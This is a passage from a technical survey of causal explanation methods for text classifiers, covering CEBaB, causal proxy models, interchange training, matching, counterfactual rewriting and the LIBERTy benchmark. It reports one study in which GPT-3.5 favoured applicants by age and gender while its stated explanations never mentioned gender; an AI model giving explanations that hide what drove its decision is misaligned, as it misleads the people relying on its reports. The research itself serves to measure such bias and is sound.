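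Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) go further in *LIBERTy*, arguing that a test based on human edits measures how well a method imitates human editing rather than how well it estimates causal effects. They replace the edits with pairs of texts that a language model generates from a known causal model. Their criticism is fair for methods that rewrite the text, because a language model that edits as crowdworkers do will get a low error even where both change the wrong things. It applies much less to the methods in the table above, none of which writes text. The difference f(x′) − f(x) is always a real effect on the network of swapping one text for another, and the only doubt is whether the swap changed only one concept.

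### Direct and total effects

Suppose a model adds 0.5 stars for a quiet restaurant and 1 star for a pleasant ambiance, and that less noise always makes the ambiance pleasant. If we rewrite only the remarks about noise, the rating rises by 0.5 stars, which is the direct effect. If we also let the ambiance improve, as it would in reality, the rating rises by 1.5 stars, which is the total effect. Gat and colleagues hold confounders fixed when measuring either effect, but hold mediators, such as ambiance here, fixed only for the direct effect.

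CEBaB instructed its editors to change one concept in a restaurant review and keep everything else constant, so their edits measure the concept's direct effect. CEBaB's causal graph assumes that no concept affects another, which makes the direct effect equal to the total effect. This assumption may not hold for real diners, because bad service, for example, could lower their opinion of the food.

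Whether to measure the direct or the total effect depends on what the user wants to know. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked the language model GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the younger applicant 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders but kept the ages, skills and personalities the same, it chose the younger applicant, now a man, only 30% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender. The direct effect reveals this bias. But a model that uses only education and work experience can still favour men if they had easier access to both. Gender has no direct effect on such a model's choices, so only the total effect shows that it favours men.

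Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, so their method excludes effects through mediators. They acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

### The assumed causal graph

In the noise example, the effect is 0.5 or 1.5 for the same network, depending on whether the graph has an arrow from noise to ambiance. We can't tell from the network whether the arrow belongs there, because the arrow describes restaurants and diners. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, note that researchers usually assume such graphs in advance, for example on an expert's advice.

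A graph can also leave out something important. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) shows that the estimated effect of one property of a text can depend heavily on how the researcher represents the rest of the text. The matching baseline has this weakness because it matches reviews only on food, ambiance and noise. The matched review may be much longer or complain about the prices, and the estimate then includes the effect of those differences.

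Toker and colleagues reply that the causal graph does not have to match the real world. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful to the model, so a test only needs a graph that allows precise interventions. This is a good defence of a benchmark, which tests every method against the same graph and the same reference effects. It is less helpful for finding out how a deployed model would treat real people. That requires the text that would really have been written if a concept had been different, which a wrong graph does not provide.

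Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues infer a graph of how a language model gets from the text to concepts and from the concepts to its answer, instead of assuming a graph of the world. They use the model being explained to propose the concepts, judge which are present and write altered texts, then run an algorithm that looks for causal links in the results. This answers a different question, since an arrow from noise to ambiance would now mean that the model infers ambiance from noise. The method relies on the model to report its own concepts correctly, and there is no known true graph to check the result against.

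## How does a causal proxy model explain another model?

The effect of service on the explained model f's output for a review is the difference between f's output for that review and its output for a version rewritten with the service changed. Usually nobody has written the second version, so the causal proxy model of Wu and colleagues, a second network, predicts what f would output for it. The network learns to do this from reviews that have both versions, and a user can then apply it to reviews without a rewritten version.

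The proxy, p, starts as a copy of f, with the same layers and weights. Training changes only p, which must keep matching f's outputs on real texts and also learn to match f's outputs on texts with one concept changed, without receiving the changed text as input. Wu and colleagues built two versions, which differ in how p receives information about the change.

### The input version

Let x be the toy review that Abraham and colleagues use for CEBaB, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." In the edited version, x′, the waiter is friendly and the rest is the same.

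During training, the program runs f on both texts and records the outputs. It then runs p on x alone, and p should reproduce f(x). It also runs p on x followed by an extra token t, which stands for "service: positive". For this input, p should output f(x′), although it never receives x′.

At first, t is a list of random numbers. Training adjusts these numbers together with the weights of p until adding t to a review changes p's output in roughly the way that good service would change f's output. With four concepts and three possible values for each, p learns twelve such tokens.

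Training makes a weighted sum of two losses as small as possible:

L_mimic = CE(f(x), p(x))

L_input = CE(f(x′), p(x; t))

CE(a, b) = −Σₖ aₖ log bₖ is the cross-entropy between two sets of probabilities, which is smallest when b equals a. If f gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is 0.50 when p gives the same probabilities, 0.69 when p gives 0.5 to each, and 1.33 when p reverses them. L_input has three times the weight of L_mimic. The program also softens both sets of probabilities before comparing them, so that p has to match the probabilities f gives to unlikely ratings as well as to the most likely one.

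For a new review there is no x′. The user adds the token, runs p, and subtracts f's output on the original text:

estimated effect = p(x; t) − f(x)

With invented numbers for the lobster review, the calculation looks like this:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x), rude waiter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| p(x; t), the proxy's prediction | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
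| f(x′), friendly waiter | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.5 |

The proxy estimates that good service would add 0.8 stars, and the actual effect is 0.9. The L2 distance between the predicted and actual changes in probability is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.

### The hidden-state version

The other version has no extra tokens. It reserves a slice of p's activations for each concept, and p receives information about a change to a concept only through that concept's slice.

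To signal good service, the program picks any other review with good service as a source, s. Suppose it is "The pasta was cold, but our waiter was charming." The program runs p on s and saves the activations in the service slice. Then it runs p on the lobster review up to the same layer, overwrites the service slice with the saved numbers, and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. This is an interchange intervention. If φₚ and hₚ are the parts of p before and after that layer, the result is

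p(x, service from s) = hₚ(food slice of x, **service slice of s**, ambiance slice of x, noise slice of x, other activations of x)

and the loss is

L_swap = CE(f(x′), p(x, service from s)).

The target is again f's output for the lobster review with a friendly waiter. If the service slice also contained information about the cold pasta, p would predict too low a rating, because the lobster in x′ is still excellent. If the slice left out the charming waiter, p would have no information about the change in service. Training on many pairs therefore pushes information about service into the service slice and other information out of it. This effect is strongest when the source differs from x in every other concept, but Wu and colleagues did not require that.

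A third loss measures how well a small classifier predicts each concept's label from its slice. L_swap has a weight of 3, and the other two losses have a weight of 1 each. To explain a new review x, the user picks a source s with the desired service value from the training data and computes p(x, service from s) − f(x).

In BERT, the slices are in the tenth of twelve layers, at a marker that BERT puts before the first word. Each slice has 192 activations, so the four slices fill all 768 activations at that position. The activations for the words stay as they were, and the last two layers can still read "rude" from them. Unlike the scores in a strict concept bottleneck, the slices do not block other routes to the output, so only the training makes p rely on them.

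Wu and colleagues chose the layer and the slice width by trying several of each. Wider slices worked better in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and the best layer was the eighth for RoBERTa and the twelfth for GPT-2. They report this search on the same test reviews as the final results, so the hidden-state version's reported errors may be slightly too low.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced training with interchange interventions to make a network follow a chosen procedure internally. Suppose the procedure adds three numbers as (a + b) + c, and one slice of the activations should hold a + b. For the input (4, 5, 6), that slice should hold 9. If we copy it into a run on (1, 2, 3), the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6, and training penalises any other answer. No known procedure can supply the right answer for restaurant reviews, so Wu and colleagues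 use f's output on the changed review instead.

### Two sources of training pairs

The better pairs come from CEBaB's human edits. Its training set has 11,728 texts, including the originals, and yields 19,684 pairs. Few other datasets have comparable pairs.

Wu and colleagues therefore also tried pairs that don't require anyone to rewrite a review. As in the matching baseline, a program picks another real review with the desired labels and treats it as x′. The 1,755 original reviews in the training set yield 74,574 such pairs. This method works wherever reviewers have rated separate aspects of what they review.

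Sampled pairs are much cruder. One pairs a single-line review that calls the food decent but not great with a review that praises a lovely evening, good service and wonderful food. The two are meant to differ only in service, but the second reviewer plainly liked the food more too.

Such pairs can still be useful, because the proxy learns from thousands of them. A sampled x′ shares only the labels with x, so p can at best predict f's average output over all reviews with the desired labels. Chance differences, such as which dish someone ordered, cancel out in that average, but a difference that tends to accompany good service, such as a higher price, remains unless it has its own label. The average also loses whatever made the original review unusual, such as its writer's fury. Human edits avoid much of both problems because they keep most of the original text.

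### The S-Learner and GPT-3

Wu and colleagues compare the proxy with two other ways of estimating an effect. The S-Learner, which did well in the original CEBaB tests, also trains a stand-in for f, but a far simpler one. A classifier b reads the four concept labels from the review, and a logistic regression l predicts f's output from those labels alone. The user then changes one label:

estimated effect = l(b(x) with service positive) − l(b(x))

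Two reviews with the same four labels get the same estimate, even if one says the waiter was a little slow and the other says he shouted at the guests. The proxy takes the whole text as input, so it can distinguish them. Gat and colleagues describe the proxy as inspired by the S-Learner.

The other rival method uses no stand-in and instead prompts GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to write the missing review. The prompt contains several training pairs as examples, followed by the review to change. The user runs f on GPT-3's text and subtracts f(x) from the result. Rewriting about 4,000 reviews cost about $50.

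GPT-3 copied the style of the examples in its prompt. Given six human edits, it turned a complaint about an unresponsive server into praise for an attentive one and left the remarks about food and ambiance unchanged. Given four sampled pairs, it responded to a couple's account of a disappointing visit to a celebrity chef's restaurant with "The service was amazing and the food was alright." It wrote a new review instead of editing the original because the sampled pairs were also unrelated reviews.

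### How accurate the proxy is

The test covers four small networks that predict star ratings: three early language models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and an LSTM, which is an older kind of network. The table gives each method's L2 error (lower is better), averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Training pairs | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | none | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
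| S-Learner | sampled | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3 | sampled | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Proxy, input version | sampled | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Proxy, hidden-state version | sampled | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| S-Learner | human edits | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3 | human edits | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Proxy, input version | human edits | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
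| Proxy, hidden-state version | human edits | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Both versions of the proxy have lower L2 errors than every earlier method, even with sampled pairs. Human edits help far more than sampled pairs, although there are only about a quarter as many. Most differences between the two versions are too small to matter, given how much the hidden-state version varied between training runs.

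An error of 0.45 is still large. A method that always predicted no change for BERT would have an error of roughly 0.8, judging by TCAV, whose estimates in the CEBaB tests were close to zero. The proxy therefore removes a little under half of that error. It could not have removed all of it, because human edits vary.

Wu and colleagues' claim that the proxy wins "in every evaluation setting by a large margin" is almost true. On RoBERTa, the hidden-state version with sampled pairs only ties with the best earlier method at estimating the size of an effect, with a norm difference of 0.45 for both. GPT-3 does better on this measure than either version of the proxy, scoring 0.36 on RoBERTa and also beating them on BERT.

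With human edits, GPT-3 nearly matched the proxy on three networks and beat it on all three measures for the LSTM. GPT-3 needed no training and only six examples per prompt, while the proxy learned from all 19,684 pairs. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, so a modern language model would probably write better edits. Wu and colleagues object that querying a large model for every explanation may be too slow or expensive, a reasonable concern for a service that explains millions of predictions.

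They take the S-Learner's failure to improve as evidence that the proxy's gains come from its training objective and not from having more data. The S-Learner is a poor control for this because it is a logistic regression on four labels, which can learn almost nothing more from extra texts. A better control, which none of the baselines provides, would average f's output over all the real reviews with the desired labels. By the argument above, the proxy learns that average from sampled pairs, but computing it directly would need no training.

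### Some of the cosine score comes free

For BERT, the cosine distance, which measures whether a predicted effect has the right direction, falls from 0.59 for the best earlier method to 0.45 with sampled pairs and 0.35 with human edits. But 0.59 seems easy to beat, since another baseline in the same work reaches 0.53 without using the concept. This baseline runs f on a random training review and subtracts f(x), and it beats the best earlier method on all four networks.

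Suppose f gives a review a 90% probability of 5 stars and a 10% probability of 4 stars. An edit that makes the service bad changes the probabilities for 1 to 5 stars by (0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, −0.7). A method that predicts 0.2 for every rating, then subtracts f(x), would estimate the change as (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, −0.7). The cosine distance between the two is only 0.17, mainly because both contain the same large drop at 5 stars. Any method that subtracts f(x) gets this benefit, including the proxy, while TCAV and the S-Learner do not subtract it.

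The proxy's score of 0.45 with sampled pairs is a modest improvement on 0.53, and its 0.35 with human edits is a substantial one. The random baseline does worse on L2 error, scoring 0.84 for BERT.

### Which part of the training matters

Wu and colleagues removed parts of the hidden-state version to find out what makes it work. These are the results for BERT with human edits. The last column is the macro-F1 score, which measures how well the network predicts star ratings, giving each rating equal weight. Higher scores are better.

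| Version | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Without the classifiers that read the slices | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Without interchange training | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random weights | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Copy of f without any training | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Interchange training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without it, the small classifiers still require each slice to encode its concept's label, but swapping the slice no longer predicts f's response. So a slice can encode a concept without controlling the output through it.

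The choice of source also affects the error. The L2 error rose from 0.45 to 0.70 when the source was a random review, whether or not it had the desired label for service. When the proxy's own classifiers picked a source with the right label, the error was 0.43, so a user does not need human labels for the sources after training.

### "Loud" and "delicious"

The slices also make it possible to ask which words affect the rating through a particular concept. Wu and colleagues adapted Integrated Gradients, a method that moves from a blank text to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly each word changes the output along the way. They count only the part of each change that passes through one concept's slice:

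effect of word j through the slice = (change in output per change in slice) × (change in slice per change in word j)

One example is a review that complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the friendly waiters and delicious pasta. In a proxy trained with interchange interventions but without the small classifiers, "loud" had the strongest negative influence through the noise slice, and "friendly" and "waiter" had the strongest positive influence through the service slice. The same calculation on f, or on a proxy trained only with the classifiers, showed no such pattern.

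In one clear mistake, "delicious" also counted towards service, so the service slice carries some information about food. Wu and colleagues suggest that errors like this could help with debugging.

An appendix gives a more worrying result for the full hidden-state version, which had the lowest errors in the table above:

| Concept | What the review says | Interchange training only | Full training |
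|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiance | tasteless decorations | −0.24 | −0.61 |
| Food | delicious pasta | +1.11 | −0.88 |
| Noise | loud music | −0.98 | −1.34 |
| Service | friendly waiters | +1.16 | +1.75 |

After full training, the food slice has a negative score, meaning it counts against a positive rating, although the review calls the pasta delicious. The score had been as high as +1.54 during training and was still +0.62 after the sixth pass through the data. This is only one review, but a user who trusted the final model's score would conclude that the pasta lowered the rating.

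An experiment on removing a concept's influence also suggests that the slices overlap. Wu and colleagues set the food concept to "unknown" in every review by swapping in slices from reviews that do not mention food. The correlation between food and the predicted rating fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for other concepts changed too.

### The proxy does not show how f works

Wu and colleagues open by saying that the gold standard for an explanation is to show what causal role a model's representations play. By that standard, the proxy explains itself better than it explains f. The service slice exists in p because of training. In the last row of the ablation table, exchanging the same 192 activations in an untrained copy of f gives nearly useless estimates, which confirms that f has no such slice. Two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways, so "friendly" may influence f's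 rating by a very different route from the one in p.

Whether this matters depends on the question. A restaurant owner who wants to know how much a predicted rating would rise with better service needs only the effect on the output, which the proxy estimates directly. The proxy does not help an engineer who wants to find and repair the part of f that responds too strongly to service.

The proxy also has demanding requirements:

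- **f's weights.** The proxy starts from them, and companies often keep them secret. Training otherwise uses only f's outputs, so a different starting point might work. The row with random weights does not settle this, because a macro-F1 score of 0.08 means that the network could not predict ratings at all.
- **Labels and pairs.** Someone has to label the concepts and then edit or match the reviews. The twelve changes in the training data are also the only ones the proxy can predict. A user who begins to suspect that prices matter needs new labels, new pairs and more training.
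- **A new proxy for every model.** Gat and colleagues accept that the method is effective but call this "a major disadvantage". An edited review, by contrast, works with any model, so a developer can use one set of edits to compare several.

The last requirement has become harder to meet because training a second copy of a current large language model just to explain the first would be very expensive, while a second BERT is cheap to train.

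All the evidence comes from CEBaB, which Toker and colleagues criticise for its short, simple texts, its four concepts and its plain causal structure. They also object to human edits, and this objection matters more for the proxy than for TCAV or the S-Learner, because the proxy was both trained and tested on such edits. If crowdworkers who edit a review to improve the service also tend to make the whole review more cheerful, the proxy learns to predict the effect of both changes and scores better on the test as a result. Sampled pairs do not have this problem, and with them the proxy's lead over earlier methods is less than half as large for BERT. Toker and colleagues compare erasure, counterfactual generation, matching and attribution on longer texts, but not causal proxies.

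### Using the proxy in place of f

Wu and colleagues answer the objection that p is a different network from f by proposing to replace f with p. If p predicts ratings as well as f does, a company can deploy p, and the explanations then describe the model people use. To test this, they measured how well p predicts its own output on edited reviews. The table shows the results for human edits, and each pair of numbers gives the input version first and the hidden-state version second.

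| Network | Macro-F1 of f | Macro-F1 of p | L2 error when p explains f | L2 error when p explains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.42, 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.40, 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.38, 0.36 |
| LSTM | 0.60 | 0.54, 0.59 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.46, 0.42 |

Replacing f with the proxy lowers accuracy little or not at all, except for the LSTM's input version. The proxy also explains itself somewhat better than it explains f, especially in the hidden-state version. With sampled pairs, however, the input version's L2 error was the same whether it explained itself or f, on all four networks.

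The reply works better for the hidden-state version, because that version estimates the effect of good service by changing activations that p also uses for its ordinary predictions. In the input version, p could process the token t with a separate computation that it doesn't use when reading a real review of a friendly waiter. Deploying the proxy means that the explanation is about the right network, but it is still an estimate. Even in the hidden-state version, an error of 0.38 for BERT means that the change p predicts in its own output often differs from the actual change when someone edits the review.

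Only whoever controls f can replace it with the proxy. A regulator or a rejected job applicant wants to understand the system that made the decision, which a better-documented replacement does not explain. The company would also have to repeat any safety or fairness checks it had run on f, because two models with the same average accuracy can behave differently in individual cases.

### Later work

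*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024), from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, leaves the main model in place and trains a stand-in beside it, so that the explainer can't reduce the main model's performance. The stand-in predicts both the concepts and f's score, and a causal graph links them. The paper's toy graph for cardiac arrest has arrows from smoking to cholesterol and to weight. To estimate the effect of smoking on the score, the user sets smoking to "absent", keeps the predictions for all the other concepts fixed, and computes the score again.

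This removes two of the causal proxy's requirements. The stand-in needs only f's outputs, so it can also explain models that are not neural networks, and it needs no pairs of original and changed inputs. But someone has to supply a nearly complete list of concepts, and an expert or an algorithm has to supply the graph. Moreira and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs and records of online purchases. They measured how closely the stand-in matched f's scores on ordinary inputs, how accurately it predicted the concepts, and how well it did the original task. None of these measures shows whether f responds to a changed concept as the graph predicts. The causal proxy has an advantage here, because its training and its tests both include f's response to changed texts.

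No independent group appears to have repeated the causal proxy experiments or extended them to large language models, but interchange training itself has spread further. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for intervening on neural networks, supports it, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it in a network that predicts blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. The glucose paper warns that the result can depend on how the researcher matches parts of the network to parts of the causal graph. Wu and colleagues had to make a similar choice for every network they explained, and their errors varied considerably with the layer they picked.

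## Which explanation methods come closest to the true causal effects?

Each model needs its own trained causal proxy. Gat and colleagues avoid this by estimating the missing text instead of the missing output. In counterfactual generation, a language model rewrites the review with one concept changed. In matching, a program searches a collection of real reviews for one that has the desired value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original. Either way, the estimated effect is the difference between f's outputs on the two texts, and the same pair can be reused for any other model.

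For the lobster review with the rude waiter, a rewrite might read "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." A match might be "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service", which has the same concept labels as the rewrite but describes a different restaurant visit. The prompt for a rewrite lists the confounders to hold fixed and, for a total effect, the mediators that may change. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster because it doesn't require a model to generate text.

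Some matching methods compare labels, as the baseline in CEBaB did. Others use an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, and pick the review whose list points in the direction most similar to the original's. Gat and colleagues trained an encoder for this task by making each review's list more similar to those of ChatGPT's rewrites of it and of reviews with the right labels, and less similar to those of rewrites that changed the wrong concept.

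### Why an explanation needs counterfactuals

Gat and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation must at least put concepts in the right order. If S is the score that a method gives to a concept change, the method is order-faithful when, on average over datasets,

S(C₁) > S(C₂) exactly when CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂).

Someone who checks a hiring model may only need to know whether gender affects its decisions more than experience does. An explanation method's scores don't have to be accurate, or even proportional to the effects, to show this.

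They then prove that no method that only analyses existing data can always meet this condition. For example, suppose that in every existing review, the food and the service are either both good or both bad. One model rates reviews by the food alone and another by the service alone, so their outputs agree on every review. Given only these reviews and outputs, a method must produce the same explanation for both models, which must be wrong for at least one of them. The proof itself adds a hidden confounder that reverses the order of two effects but leaves the texts unchanged.

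The other half of the theorem is that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. This guarantee is limited because it assumes that f's output on the approximations is right on average, which is what a user wants to know about a given rewrite or match. Matching would also fail in the example above, since the files contain no review with good service and bad food.

On CEBaB, rewriting was clearly better than matching. Gat and colleagues explained five models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and averaged the L2, cosine and norm errors over 24 concept changes. Rewrites had errors of 0.28 to 0.32, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method, the specially trained encoder, and 0.66 for picking a random review with the desired value. A small language model trained on human edits wrote the best rewrites, slightly ahead of ChatGPT. Averaging over ten rewrites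 or ten matches lowered the errors to 0.24 for the best rewrites and 0.46 for the best matches.

When the researchers added the human edits to the candidates, the encoder's error fell to 0.09. The encoder could pick out a good counterfactual, but there was seldom one among the ordinary reviews.

### LIBERTy: texts from a known causal model

These errors all treat human edits as the truth. LIBERTy, which Toker and colleagues published in January 2026, replaces the edits with texts from a causal model whose equations the researchers wrote themselves. It produces a text and its counterfactual in four steps:

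1. A program draws random noise and computes the value of every concept from the equations.
2. GPT-4o writes a text that expresses those values. It also receives a template for the structure and a persona with details such as hobbies.
3. The program changes one concept, keeps all the noise as it was, and recomputes every concept that depends on the changed one.
4. GPT-4o writes the text again from the new values, with the same template and persona.

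In the data on job applicants, for example, the equation for education is

education = round(0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise),

where each concept has a number as its code. Take a Hispanic woman (race 1, gender 0) in the middle age group (1) whose noise is 0.4. The sum is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If the program changes her gender to male (1) and keeps the noise, the sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. GPT-4o then writes a statement for a man with a master's degree, so the comparison measures the total effect of gender, including its effect through education.

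GPT-4o always outputs its most likely next word, because random sampling would add noise that nobody could hold fixed. The templates and personas provide the variety that sampling would otherwise have added.

| Dataset | Text | What the explained model predicts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview between a nurse and a personnel officer | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
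| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | One of three grades | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words, and each dataset has seven or eight concepts besides the label. In the disease data, the label causes the symptoms.

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and gave only instructions to Llama-3.1 (eight billion parameters) and GPT-4o. The methods were counterfactual generation, five kinds of matching, linear erasure and ConceptSHAP. The study did not include causal proxy models, so we don't know how those would rank. The version that learns from sampled pairs could be included, since it needs no rewritten texts.

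### Computing order-faithfulness

LIBERTy turns the order condition into a score. For one text and two concept changes, the program subtracts one true effect from the other, does the same with the predicted effects, and counts how many entries of the two differences have the same sign. Here is an invented case with three grades, where one change improves the applicant's education and the other adds a certificate:

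| | Weak | Qualified | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of education | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| True effect of certificate | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| **True difference** | **−0.20** | **−0.10** | **+0.30** |
| Predicted effect of education | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Predicted effect of certificate | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| **Predicted difference** | **−0.10** | **+0.05** | **+0.05** |

Two of the three signs agree, so the order-faithfulness is 0.67. The predicted effects are much too small, but that doesn't lower the score. The final figure is an average over texts and pairs of changes.

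Generated counterfactuals scored 0.10 for Llama on the disease data, far below the score of about 0.5 that random signs would get here. A likely reason is that many rewrites left Llama's output unchanged, and a predicted difference of exactly zero has no sign to match that of the true effect.

### Matching wins

The error in this table is again the mean of the L2, cosine and norm distances. Each matching method averages over the three closest texts.

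| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | Matches texts with a DeBERTa encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Concept probabilities | Matches texts on the predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Concept labels | Matches texts on the predicted values of the other concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Sentence encoder | Matches texts on general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
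| Untuned encoder | Matches texts with DeBERTa before fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | Has Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure | Deletes the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The winning method had an advantage on DeBERTa, one of the five explained models, because the method's encoder is the same kind of network trained for the same task. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa and 0.48 for GPT-4o. Without DeBERTa, its average error would be about 0.39, still lower than the 0.46 for matching on concept probabilities.

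Linear erasure used LEACE, which changes the activations as little as possible so that no linear classifier can detect the concept. The estimated effect is the resulting change in f's output. Erasure makes sense for a symptom, which a patient can lack, but not for gender, because deleting "gender" doesn't turn a woman into a man. Toker and colleagues therefore ran it only on the disease data, with the three models they had trained. On those same cases, generated counterfactuals had an average error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47, so erasure's last place is less decisive than it looks in the table.

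ConceptSHAP gives one score per concept for a whole dataset, so it was included only in a second test, which compared rankings of concepts by overall importance. It ordered 33% to 45% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, while random ordering would get 50%. The fine-tuned encoder got 78% to 88%. For DeBERTa on the disease data, the three symptoms with the largest effects were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness, while ConceptSHAP's top three were dizziness, a blocked nose and weakness. As in the film-review experiment of Yeh and colleagues, ConceptSHAP's shares poorly predicted the effect of changing a concept.

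### Why did the ranking reverse?

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to CEBaB's use of human edits as reference texts, which lets a rewrite get a low error by imitating the way people edit. This explanation fits the result of a second test, which Gat and colleagues built from tweets. GPT-4 edited the tweets to produce the reference texts, and ChatGPT's rewrites again beat the best matching method, with an error of 0.39 against 0.59. However, matching was at a disadvantage in this test because the candidates were always about other subjects.

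On LIBERTy, the error from rewriting seems more likely to come from wording than from having to estimate, without the equations, how a change spreads to other concepts. That estimate can't be the main problem, because rewriting had its highest error, 0.67, on the disease data, where five of the seven symptoms affect no other concept. A matched text comes from GPT-4o and the same prompts as the reference, so it probably describes mild dizziness in a similar way. Gemini describes it differently, and a model trained on GPT-4o's phrases may not respond as strongly.

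The choice of prompt also made rewriting slightly less accurate. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV data and chose one that names the confounders and mediators, describing it as the best. It ranked third in their results, with an error of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for a prompt that lists all the concepts. The difference is much too small to change the ranking of explanation methods.

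The fine-tuned encoder's success is harder to explain. Training an encoder to predict the label should place texts with the same label close together. The closest match would then tend to get the same output as the original, and the estimated effect would be too small. On CEBaB, an encoder trained to predict the star rating had an error of 0.66, the same as a random match. Toker and colleagues write that their comparison of matching methods agrees with the earlier one, but the method that did best on LIBERTy is similar to one that failed on CEBaB.

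### Human edits or synthetic texts?

LIBERTy's strength is that its reference effects, including those that pass through other concepts, follow from equations anyone can inspect. Thirteen people who checked samples of the texts found an average of 94% of the intended concept values, though only 85% in the CV data. They rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility.

But GPT-4o can change more than the equations require. In one published pair, an applicant's socioeconomic status rises from low to medium while every other listed concept stays the same. The new statement also says that she has led teams and increased "client engagement". Neither claim is in the original, and a CV grader may well reward them. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the causal model, so by their definition these additions are part of the effect of socioeconomic status. For someone testing whether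 a grader is biased against poorer applicants, they are the same flaw as the spelling corrections a crowdworker makes while rewriting a review to describe better service.

Synthetic text is the better standard for testing whether a method can recover effects in a process with known rules. Human edits are closer to the language that most deployed models process, and they suit questions about direct effects. Methods tend to score better on the standard whose style their texts share, so good results on both would be more convincing than a good result on one. Matching on concept labels is the safest choice across the two standards, although it is mediocre on both, with errors of 0.45 and 0.58. It is most worth trying when many labelled texts are available from the same source as the model's inputs.

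### How sensitive are the models themselves?

The same pairs of texts show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which gives at most 2, and compare the result with the effect that the equations give the concept. These are some of the figures for workplace violence:

| | Race | Gender | Age | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
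| Effect in the equations | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Qwen-2.5, trained on the data | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o reacted weakly to gender and age but strongly to the nurse's department. In the CV data, GPT-4o and Llama also reacted less to race, gender and age than the dataset's equations imply. Toker and colleagues suggest that the models' developers trained them to ignore such traits. This may be partly true of GPT-4o, but it reacted to race in the violence data more strongly than any other model did. Llama reacted weakly to every concept in that data, which looks like low sensitivity in general rather than a safeguard against bias. Neither model had learned from these datasets, so there was little reason to expect either to reproduce their equations.

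Even the small numbers may overstate the effect of the concepts. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, had the language model DeepSeek-R1 answer 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. They propose counting only the effect beyond that of a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they applied this test to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant, about as many as expected by chance at the usual threshold. The test can still find real bias, since it detected a clear gender effect in models that guess people's occupations from biographies. LIBERTy's sensitivity scores have no such baseline, so Llama's scores in the violence data, all between 0.20 and 0.23, could be due entirely to changes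 in wording.

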